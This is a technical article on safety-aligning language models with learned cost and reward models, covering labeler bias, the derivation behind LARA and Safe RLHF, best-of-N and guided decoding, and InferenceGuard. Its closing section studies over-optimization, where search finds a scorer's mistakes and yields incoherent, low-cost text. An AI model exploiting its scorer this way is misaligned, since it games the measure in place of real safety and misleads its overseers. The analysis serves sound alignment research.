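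PKU-SafeRLHF includes "splitting the country" in its definition of endangering national security, and it lists organizing for regional independence as an example of severe harm. A medium-sized protest without a permit counts as moderate harm. Labelers in Edinburgh or Barcelona might well regard some of this as ordinary politics. A cost model that learned these labels accurately would tend to assign higher costs to answers that help with such activities, and a developer who downloaded the model would see only the cost score.

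Recent studies suggest that the choice of labelers matters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that culture was an important factor in safety ratings, even in two general datasets not designed to bring out cultural differences. It also notes earlier findings that a person's moral values or rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic groups do, so hiring from more countries would address only part of the problem. In a study of AI-generated images, *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that most people rated harm to others above harm to themselves, but the size of the gap varied between groups of raters. Raters seemed to have different potential victims in mind.

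GPT-4's part in PKU-SafeRLHF raises the question of whose views an AI assistant favors. The evidence is mildly reassuring. Across four labeling tasks and three language models, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that a model's agreement with a person depended mainly on how contested the item was, and much less on the person's demographic group. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, found a similar pattern when it measured agreement between GPT-4o and human labelers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for ambiguous prompts, and it varied less by language, from 0.63 for Gujarati to 0.69 for Hindi. But adding GPT-4 doesn't supply a neutral standard, because models also disagree with each other about what makes an answer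 safe (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026).

Given these studies, some of the Safe RLHF cost model's scores would probably change with labelers from elsewhere, especially on political and ambiguous questions, but none of the studies measured how many would change or by how much.

### Gaps in coverage

Ji, Liu and colleagues warn that the 14 categories may not cover every kind of harm, and that child abuse and animal abuse have far fewer examples than violence. PKU-SafeRLHF added categories including copyright, human trafficking and environmental damage. But its list has no separate category for child abuse or self-harm, so labelers had to put those cases under broader ones such as physical or psychological harm.

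Other gaps in the guidelines are deliberate. BeaverTails treats a false statement as harmful only if it concerns safety, law or morality. One sample answer wrongly gives January 6, 2021 as the date of an election in Ukraine, and the guidelines class it as safe. A low cost from a model trained on these labels therefore doesn't mean that an answer is true.

The cost model outputs a number for every answer, including answers unlike any that people labeled. Safe RLHF, for example, used only single questions and answers, and Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work. Software that reads a cost of −2 for the tenth message in a conversation cannot detect from that number alone that the model never trained on longer conversations.

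Later datasets can inherit these gaps. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) took 10,000 examples from BeaverTails and replaced their human preference labels with labels from the BeaverTails reward and cost models, which it used as "oracles". Those models had learned from the original workers' labels.

### Human judgment at decision time

Once training ends, the cost model can score answers without further labels. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, use a reward model and a cost model to steer a frozen policy, and no person rates the answers as the system writes them.

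These learned cost models depend on human judgment. Chittepu and colleagues describe Safe RLHF's cost model as learned from "harmfulness preference labels". People made those labels months or years before a user typed the question. The same is true of Pandit and colleagues' classifier, although its labelers judged answers one at a time.

The two teams used human labels to build their cost models, but this doesn't show that every scorer needs them. The loss requires a label for the more harmful answer in each pair and a +1 or −1 for each answer, and it works the same way whether a person, a language model or a program supplies them.

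## How can a learned cost steer a model whose weights stay fixed?

A cost model outputs a number for each answer, but the number has no effect until software uses it. Safe RLHF uses it during fine-tuning, while Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), published by Chittepu and colleagues in July 2026, uses it at decision time. Both methods start from the same goal, and a short derivation shows that they have the same target behavior.

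### From a budget to a formula

LARA uses a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a reward model $r$ and a cost model $c$. The goal is a policy that earns a high reward and stays close to the reference model, while its average cost stays within a budget $\tau$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le \tau$$

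This is the RLHF objective with one added condition. To solve it, Chittepu and colleagues first replace the budget with a penalty of $\lambda$ points of reward for each point of cost, so an answer's net score is $r-\lambda c$. If at least one policy has an average cost below the budget, some value of $\lambda$ leads to the same solution as the budget does.

Now fix the price and consider a single prompt. The task is to choose a probability $q(y)$ for each answer so as to maximize

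$$\sum_y q(y)\Big[r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The solution is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best choice, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the net score:

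$$r-\lambda c=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\beta\log Z_\lambda$$

Putting this into the sum cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves

$$\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only optimal choice.

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$ and then rescales. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=1$, one extra point of cost divides an answer's weight by about 2.7. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises that factor to about 22,000. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however good its score.

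Keeping the reference probability in the formula also guards against strange text. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026), which steers a frozen model toward the same kind of target, warns that searching only for the highest reward can produce unnatural answers that the model would almost never write.

### The price of harm

Economists call a number like $\lambda$ a shadow price. If developers tighten the budget by a small amount, the best achievable value of the objective falls by $\lambda$ times that amount.

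A higher price never raises the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$, so software can find the right price by binary search:

1. The frozen model writes several answers to each of a set of calibration prompts. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 20 answers per prompt.
2. The reward model and the cost model score every answer once.
3. Software tries the $\lambda$ in the middle of a range. It weights each answer by $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$, computes the weighted average cost for each prompt, and averages over the prompts.
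4. If the result is above the budget, the price is too low, so software discards the lower half of the range. Otherwise it discards the upper half. It then returns to step 3 until the range is narrow enough.

The search is fast because each new guess at the penalty reuses the old answers and scores. Chittepu and colleagues repeated it on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data in about two minutes. They then used a penalty near the top of the resulting range, in case users' prompts were riskier than the calibration prompts.

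They also varied the budget for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, using best-of-20 selection. Without a penalty on harm, the average cost was −3.50, which already met a budget of −3. Meeting a budget of −4 required a penalty of 0.61, −4.25 required 1.66, and −4.5 required 17.4. No penalty could bring the average down to −5, because selection can only choose among answers that the frozen model writes.

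The budgets are hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, a model from Alibaba, because the two models started from different average costs. They say they trained their cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry objective. If that means they used only comparisons, without Safe RLHF's safe/unsafe labels, the zero point is arbitrary and a cost of −4 doesn't correspond to any particular level of safety. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* by requiring the new policy's average safety score to beat the reference model's by a set margin. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the difference between the two averages.

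### An example with three answers

Suppose a user makes a risky request and the frozen model has three possible answers. Answer A complies fully, B offers safer help, and C refuses.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | −2 |

Let $\beta=1$ and let the budget be zero. With no penalty for harm ($\lambda=0$), A's weight is $0.6\times e^{2}$, or 4.43, B's is $0.3\times e^{1}$, or 0.82, and C's is 0.1. Dividing by the total of 5.35 gives A a probability of 83%. At $\lambda=1$, A's net score is $2-2=0$, so its weight falls to 0.6. B and C each have a net score of 2, so their weights rise to 2.22 and 0.74, and A's probability falls to 17%.

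| | A | B | C | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.70 |
| $\lambda=0$ | 83% | 15% | 2% | 1.47 |
| $\lambda=0.67$ | 37% | 51% | 12% | about 0 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 17% | 62% | 21% | −0.70 |

A binary search between 0 and 2 would first try 1, where the cost is too low, and then 0.5, where the cost is 0.42, which is too high. It would try 0.75 next and continue until it settled near 0.67.

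Even with that penalty, the harmful answer appears 37% of the time. The budget limits the average cost, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite their earlier work on rare but severe failures, which an average can hide.

Now suppose different labelers had judged A harmless, as could easily happen with a question about an unauthorized protest, and the cost model had learned a cost of −2 for it. At $\lambda=1$, A's net score is $2+2=4$, its weight is $0.6\times e^{4}$, or 32.8, and its probability is 92%. The frozen model, the rewards, the formula and $\lambda$ are unchanged, so the labels alone have turned A from an answer users would rarely see into one they would nearly always see.

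Recalibrating $\lambda$ wouldn't help. With the new labels, every answer has a negative cost, so the average cost is within budget even at $\lambda=0$, where A would get 83%. The software also wouldn't detect the problem. At $\lambda=1$ it would compute an average cost of −1.94, whereas the average under the original labels would be 1.73.

### Three routes to the same target

The derivation does not determine how a system should produce answers with the probabilities in $\pi_\lambda$. Developers can achieve these probabilities, at least approximately, through reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization (DPO) or selection at decision time.

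Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights until its probabilities come close to the target. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues alternate between two updates. One changes the policy's weights to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and the other raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above a set limit and lowers it when the average is below. Huang and colleagues object that this takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, since the policy has to keep adapting as $\lambda$ changes. They instead find $\lambda$ first, using a fixed set of scored answers from the reference model, and then fine-tune the policy once.

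That first stage is almost the same calculation as LARA's, two years earlier. Both methods estimate $\lambda$ from the reference model's answers by minimizing the same kind of function. Huang and colleagues then use $\lambda$ to train the policy, whereas Chittepu and colleagues use it to choose among a frozen policy's answers.

DPO reaches the target without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same formula without a cost term and solve it for the reward:

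$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

So if a policy is optimal for some reward, we can recover that reward from its probabilities, apart from the $Z$ term. In the example at $\lambda=0$, A's probability rises from 60% to 83%, a factor of 1.38, and B's falls from 30% to 15%, a factor of 0.51. The first factor is about 2.72 times the second, and the logarithm of 2.72 is 1, which is A's reward minus B's.

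The $Z$ term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels. What remains is $k(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. Rafailov and colleagues put it into the usual loss for a reward model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log k(y_w)-\beta\log k(y_l)\big)$$

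Training raises the probability of the preferred answer, $y_w$, relative to the other, $y_l$, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. It uses the same comparisons that would have trained a reward model. Huang and colleagues extend the idea to safety budgets, with a version that learns from human comparisons of helpfulness and safety.

A policy trained this way can also serve as a scorer. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies from before and after DPO and, at each step, chooses the plausible token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. It uses this comparison because the target still depends on the reference model's probabilities. In the example at $\lambda=1$, B and C have the same net score, but B is three times as likely because the reference model generated it three times as often.

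Selection at decision time leaves the policy's weights unchanged but must be repeated for every prompt. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute up front, after which each answer takes one run of the policy, compared with sixteen for best-of-16. All three routes can use the same human labels.

### Best-of-N

Software can't simply draw answers from $\pi_\lambda$, because $Z_\lambda$ is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. Decision-time methods therefore approximate $\pi_\lambda$ by sampling.

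With LARA, best-of-N returns the answer with the highest $r-\lambda c$ among the N answers. N takes the place of $\beta$ in controlling how far the results drift from the reference model, and the procedure doesn't use $Z$.

To see how far, let $u$ be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. An answer of rank $u$ wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$, and any of the N draws could be the winner. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the answer's reference probability by about $Nu^{N-1}$. The average logarithm of this factor is the drift:

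$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for divergences that use natural logarithms). For N = 100, it is 3.62 nats, so the drift grows slowly with N.

This expression is an upper bound on the drift, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, though many papers treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the good one with probability $1-1/2^N$, so the drift cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the expression keeps growing with N. The expression is accurate when every answer is so unlikely that the model would almost never write the same one twice. They also showed that the winner beats a fresh answer from the reference model at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 94% for N = 16, because the fresh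 answer is one more draw with the same chance as the others of being the best.

Best-of-N doesn't generally reproduce the target distribution, because it uses only the order of the scores. It treats a winner that leads by 0.01 points the same as one that leads by 100, whereas the target favors the second far more. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two multipliers, $Nu^{N-1}$ and the exponential of the reward, to work out when the two distributions are identical. They match only if reward and rank have a particular relationship, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary reward model to satisfy it.

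The choice of N matters a lot in the three-answer example. At $\lambda=0.67$, B has the highest net score, then C, then A. Best-of-2 returns A 36% of the time, B 51% and C 13%, which happens to be very close to the target. Best-of-16 returns B 99.7% of the time, so the average cost is about −1 instead of zero. Chittepu and colleagues say that, for best-of-N, the calibrated $\lambda$ "corresponds directly to the expected-cost constrained optimum", but this is too strong for an arbitrary N. In their own test, the mismatch was small and on the safe side. Best-of-20 had an average cost of −4.13, slightly under the budget of −4.

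Evidence suggests that the gap between best-of-N and drift-penalized reinforcement learning is often small. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about the model. In its simulations with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence did not exceed 0.01 nats for any N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed under 0.5 nats. But *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outcomes in which best-of-N stays well short of the best trade-off between reward and drift until N is about 50.

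That paper also proposes a remedy, which is to pick one of the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, instead of always returning the winner. The divergence from the exact target then shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$, 16 draws leave a divergence of at most 0.017 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, the same bound is over 300 nats, which is too loose to be useful. A small $\beta$ concentrates the target on a few high-scoring answers, and 16 draws may not include any of them.

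### Scoring unfinished answers

Best-of-N has to finish every candidate before it can reject any. Guided decoding applies the scores while the model is still writing. At each step, software adjusts the frozen model's probabilities for the next token:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{s(x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $y_t$ is a possible next token, and $s$ is a score for the fragment that ends with $y_t$. Rescaling is now easy because the sum covers only the vocabulary.

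A good $s$ is hard to find. The method ARGS applies the ordinary reward or cost model directly to fragments. But Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a scorer trained only on whole answers may give a fragment any score at all, because the training loss compares only finished answers. In their extreme case, a scorer rates every finished answer correctly and every fragment at zero. Guided decoding with this scorer would follow the reference model for every token except the last.

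A fragment such as "The safest way to do this is" is hard to judge because it could introduce either a warning or instructions. To match the target exactly, software would have to multiply each token's reference probability by the average of $\exp(\text{net score}/\beta)$ over all the ways the frozen model might finish the answer. That average is infeasible to compute for the same reason as $Z$.

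One approach, from Rashid and colleagues, is to train the scorer on the beginnings of answers. They assume that if a labeler preferred one answer to another, its first ten tokens are also better than the other's first ten, and likewise for every other length. The score then estimates how likely an answer with a given beginning is to win a comparison. Labelers don't have to judge partial answers, but the assumption can be wrong, for instance when a harmful answer opens politely.

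In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues train a value model to predict the average final score if the frozen model continues from a given fragment. In the simpler version, the frozen model writes complete answers, the reward model scores each one, and the value model learns to predict that score from every fragment along the way. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores a fragment by its best possible ending.

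These choices can lead to different decisions. Suppose $\beta=1$ and two next tokens are equally likely under the reference model. After the first token, half of the endings have a net score of 0 and half have a score of 4. After the second, every ending scores 3. The exact rule gives the tokens weights of 27.8 and 20.1, making the first slightly more likely. A value model uses the average scores, 2 and 3, which give weights of 7.4 and 20.1 and make the second much more likely. Scoring by the best ending gives weights of 54.6 and 20.1, making the first much more likely. Chittepu and colleagues call LARA a heuristic when a guided decoder uses its $\lambda$, because such decoders don't sample from $\pi_\lambda$.

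Software can also choose a block of tokens at a time. In Mudgal and colleagues' version, the frozen model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the value model scores them, and the software adds the best one to the answer before the next round. If the block is as long as the whole answer, this is the same as best-of-K, as *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Shorter blocks need fewer draws because a good continuation is easier to find than a whole answer that is good throughout. Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward as best-of-K with up to ten times fewer draws per step. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, use more of the draws on the early blocks, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each of four blocks, because the first words often determine whether an answer will be harmful.

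### Next-token reward models

Another way to deal with fragments is to generate complete answers for every candidate token and score those. In her talk *Alignment on the Fly*, Furong Huang of the University of Maryland said this method is accurate but took 14 hours to produce a 500-token response (Huang, 2025). Her group's later method, presented in *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), cut the time to 20 seconds.

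GenARM's scorer is a second language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities that $\pi_r$ assigns to its tokens. The scorer can therefore rate every possible next token in a single run, and software combines the two models:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Xu and colleagues proved that any reward function has an equivalent of this form that predicts the same preferences and leads to the same target. When they trained a scorer on harmlessness comparisons from the Peking University group, it gave high scores to words like "respect" and "kind" in one answer and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in another. The scorer can be much smaller than the model it guides. For example, a scorer with 7 billion weights can guide a model with 70 billion. Developers can also train one scorer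 for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and change their relative influence without retraining either. *UniARM* (2026) develops this kind of scorer further for balancing several goals, and traces such methods to the formula Rafailov and colleagues used.

Huang opened her talk by asking whether she could align large language models "without ever having to train them". She later said of the scorer, "You only need trajectory level preference data", meaning preference labels on complete answers, which an ordinary reward model also needs. Her method therefore removes the need to fine-tune the large model but still depends on ordinary preference labels.

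### What developers still train

For LARA, Chittepu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on demonstrations to get the reference models. They then trained a reward model and a cost model on BeaverTails' human comparisons. For guided decoding, they also trained reward and cost models for fragments, and value models for both scores. Each of these took two high-end GPUs, compared with four for Safe RLHF. They skipped only the last stage of the usual process, in which the policy learns from the scores.

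The value models needed no additional human labels because they learned to predict the scores of existing models. But any mistake the labelers had taught the cost model would carry over to its value model, and from there to every token.

Some scorers don't need human labels. In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues used the length of an answer as its reward, and the same value model and decoding procedure still worked.

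## Does steering at decision time work as well as fine-tuning?

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA, their method for steering a frozen model, with other methods in July 2026 and found that fine-tuning with Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any decision-time method. But best-of-N, a decision-time method, came close to SafeDPO, which also changes the policy's weights. In separate experiments, a frozen model steered by InferenceGuard got a better safety score than a model fine-tuned with Safe RLHF, though InferenceGuard took about a minute per answer.

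### LARA against fine-tuned models

Every method started from the same fine-tuned copies of two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Safe RLHF and SafeDPO then changed the policy's weights. SafeDPO used supervised learning on preference labels that Chittepu and colleagues had adjusted for safety. The decision-time methods were best-of-20 and three guided decoders: ARGS, PARGS (the method from Rashid and colleagues) and CD-Q (the value model from Mudgal and colleagues). The team ran the decision-time methods with no penalty on harm, with LARA's calibrated penalty and with a larger one. For best-of-20 with Llama, the penalty $\lambda$ was 0, 0.6 and 2, respectively.

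For Llama, the team evaluated answers to 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails. A reward model and a cost model from the Peking University group scored the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. For Qwen, the team used 256 prompts and published the results only as a plot.

| Method (Llama) | Peking University's scorers | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
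| Safe RLHF | Best balance of all methods | Best balance of all methods |
| SafeDPO | Less helpful than best-of-20, with similar harmlessness | About level with best-of-20 |
| Best-of-20 with LARA's $\lambda$ | Best balance at decision time | About level with SafeDPO |
| CD-Q | Less helpful than the reference model, but the most harmless guided decoder | Strongest guided decoder |
| ARGS and PARGS | Less helpful than the reference model | Poor helpfulness |

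All three guided decoders made Llama less helpful than it was without steering, but also less harmful, according to the Peking University scores. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the weakness of ARGS and PARGS to how they score unfinished text. The team used the same guidance weight in all three decoders, so a lower weight might have preserved more helpfulness.

Best-of-20 and Safe RLHF each had a disadvantage in the comparison. Best-of-20 can move at most about 2.05 nats from the reference model, while reinforcement learning has no such limit, so Safe RLHF may have won partly by moving further. But the team ran Safe RLHF with the original paper's settings, which Dai and colleagues had chosen for larger models, and it might have won by more with settings chosen for Llama. SafeDPO had no public code, so the team wrote its own version.

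Chittepu and colleagues also report that any penalty smaller than the calibrated $\lambda$ would break the budget. Judging by their own figures, though, the calibrated value was probably somewhat higher than necessary. With a budget of −4, Llama's average cost was −4.13 at the calibrated value of 0.605 and −3.89 at 0.266. Linear interpolation between those two points gives a cost of −4 at about 0.42. Some of the excess was deliberate, because the team had chosen a cautious value.

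The team also proved a bound on the calibration error, but it is far too loose to explain why the method works. One term in it, for the error from drawing only $K$ answers per prompt, is

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt K}\Big(\rho+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\Big),\qquad \rho=\exp\!\Big(\frac{2(R+\Lambda C)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $R$, $C$ and $\Lambda$ are the largest possible reward, cost and penalty. If all three are 1, $\beta$ is 1 and $K$ is 20, this term allows the estimated average cost to be wrong by about 345 points, even though no cost can exceed 1. The measured costs are much better evidence that calibration works.

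### Why GPT-4o-mini's grades barely changed with λ

GPT-4o-mini gave best-of-20 answers nearly the same grades whether they were chosen with no penalty, the calibrated penalty or the larger penalty. The answers chosen without a penalty were highly harmful according to the Peking University scores.

Chittepu and colleagues blame the way GPT-4o-mini grades. Across all methods and penalties, its helpfulness and harmlessness grades had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers from Peking University. If GPT-4o-mini mostly gives one overall quality grade, it will miss a change that makes answers a little less helpful and a little less harmful. Chittepu and colleagues therefore recommend the learned scorers for measuring the trade-off.

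This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness grades rose with $\lambda$ for all three guided decoders. The effect may have been small with best-of-20. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.6 lowered Llama's average cost by 0.63 points. If every pair of answers differed by that amount, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that labelers call the unpenalized answer more harmful 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

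The Peking University scorers are also less independent of LARA than GPT-4o-mini is. The group that made them also made BeaverTails, which supplied the labels for LARA's own scorers, so the two sets of scorers probably share some errors. An answer that benefits from one of those errors would score well in both selection and evaluation. Human ratings would have helped settle which evaluator was right, but the study has none.

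### InferenceGuard's running budget

LARA limits the average cost over many answers. InferenceGuard, from Ji and colleagues, gives each answer its own budget and keeps track of how much is left as the model writes:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=10$$

Here $z_t$ is the remaining budget, $c_t$ is the cost of the latest piece of text, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of 0.999. Because $\gamma$ is close to 1, the update is almost plain subtraction. Pieces of text with costs of 2, 3 and 1 reduce a budget of 10 to about 4. If the next piece costs 6, the budget falls below zero, and the answer gets a penalty too large for any reward to offset.

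To write an answer of up to 128 tokens, the system works in blocks:

1. The frozen model writes 128 possible continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Software scores them by expected reward and gives the large penalty to those that exceed the budget or seem likely to.
3. If none is acceptable, the model tries once more. This time, software bans every token that appeared at the same position in the failed attempts.
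4. Software keeps the best 32 and returns to step 1 until the answers are complete, then returns the best one.

The version with the highest safety rates also uses the critic, which is about a tenth the size of the language model. For each training question in PKU-SafeRLHF, the frozen language model wrote five answers, and a reward model and a cost model scored them. The critic learned to predict, from the language model's internal states, whether an answer would finish within budget and what reward it would get. Step 2 applies the penalty to a continuation if the critic predicts a 50% chance or less of finishing within budget.

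Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, using Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, the version of Alpaca fine-tuned with Safe RLHF. In the results below, "budget" methods penalize answers whose cost exceeds a limit, as InferenceGuard does, and the "fixed penalty" method subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward.

| Model and method | Answers within budget | Average reward | Average cost | Seconds per answer |
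|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no steering | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500 with budget | 65.74% | 7.78 | 0.42 | 145 |
| Alpaca, beam search with budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 0.64 | 39 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | −0.63 | 65 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | −1.01 | 71 |
| Beaver, no steering | 75.89% | 5.83 | −2.89 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, beam search with fixed penalty | 87.35% | 8.63 | −4.21 | 64 |
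| Beaver, beam search with budget | 97.36% | 10.31 | −2.94 | 39 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 39 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. A journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

In the table, steering kept more answers within budget than fine-tuning did, a comparison Ji and colleagues don't draw attention to. Fine-tuning Alpaca into Beaver raised the share within budget from 29% to 76%, while steering Alpaca with InferenceGuard raised it to 91% without changing its weights. Combining the two did best. But steering had a large advantage because it searched directly for answers that would do well on this measure. It also took 65 times as long as Alpaca without steering.

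Most of the gain on Alpaca seems to come from step 3. Beam search with a budget works much like InferenceGuard without the critic, except that it never retries. With 128 continuations each, beam search kept 59% of answers within budget, compared with 88% for InferenceGuard without the critic. Doubling beam search's continuations to 256 raised its rate only to 62%, so extra draws alone don't explain the difference. Adding the critic to InferenceGuard raised its rate by another three percentage points.

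However, banning tokens forces the model to use words it would not otherwise have used. When a user asked how to cause an economic panic, InferenceGuard with the critic returned a refusal that included "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". The refusal is safe, but it reads like something the model would rarely write on its own.

The results for Beaver also show that an average cost can be misleading. Beam search with a fixed penalty had a much lower average cost than InferenceGuard (−4.21 compared with −2.94), but 13% of its answers exceeded the budget, while none of InferenceGuard's did. Its very safe answers had pulled down the average. The comparison doesn't test LARA, though, because Ji and colleagues set the penalty by hand instead of calibrating it.

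### The meaning of "almost surely safe"

Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy for their problem stays within budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1. They assign an infinite penalty to any answer that exceeds the budget, so a policy with any chance of writing such an answer has an infinite average penalty. If the best policy has a finite average penalty, it has no chance of exceeding the budget.

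The theorem applies to an ideal policy, which InferenceGuard only approximates with a limited search. Nearly 9% of its answers with Alpaca still exceeded the budget. With Beaver, the search found an acceptable answer every time, but Beaver had already learned to avoid most unsafe answers.

The theorem also assumes that costs are never negative, so a budget can never grow. But many of the average costs in the experiments are negative. If the software adds up raw scores from the cost model, a few harmless sentences could restore enough budget to allow a harmful one.

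A more serious limit is that "safe" means "within a budget of 10 according to a learned cost model", and Ji and colleagues used the same model to train the critic, guide the search and measure the result. If the model gives a low cost to a harmful answer, the search may choose that answer and the evaluation will count it as safe. The 100% rate therefore shows that the search can stay within the cost model's budget, but not that people would call every answer safe. Showing that would require people, or at least a scorer trained on different labels, to check the answers.

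### Over-optimization under both routes

Any method that optimizes for high scores will find the scorer's mistakes more often than chance, whether or not it changes the policy's weights. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how this problem scales. Two years later, Rafailov, Chittepu and others found the same problem in methods such as DPO, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't remove it.

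Suppose one in 1,000 answers from a frozen model is bad but gets the highest score. Best-of-N returns such an answer whenever one appears among the N draws. The chance of this is 1.6% for N = 16, 9.5% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000. Using more compute to draw more answers therefore makes a bad result more likely, even though the average score keeps rising.

In reinforcement learning, the drift penalty $\beta$ plays a similar role. If the bad answer scores one point higher than every other answer, the ideal policy gives it a probability of about 0.3% when $\beta$ is 1 and 96% when $\beta$ is 0.1. Best-of-16 is worse than reinforcement learning when $\beta$ is 1 and far better when $\beta$ is 0.1, so neither method is safer in general.

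Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the reference model. It is also easier to correct than a fine-tuned policy. A developer who discovers a problem can lower N immediately, but a fine-tuned policy has the mistake in its weights, so fixing it takes more training or a return to an older copy.

Ji and colleagues' experiments seem to include a clear case of over-optimization at decision time. When ARGS steered Beaver with only the cost model, 98.4% of the answers were within budget, but the average reward fell from 5.83 to 0.01. With Alpaca, one of its answers began, "There has yet, to date, been nobody who has demonstrated any knowledge", and never became coherent. Text like this has a low cost because it contains no usable instructions for doing harm. The reward model's scores revealed the problem here, but they could not have done so if the search had been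 exploiting that model's own mistakes.

### Is best-of-N the best way to choose?

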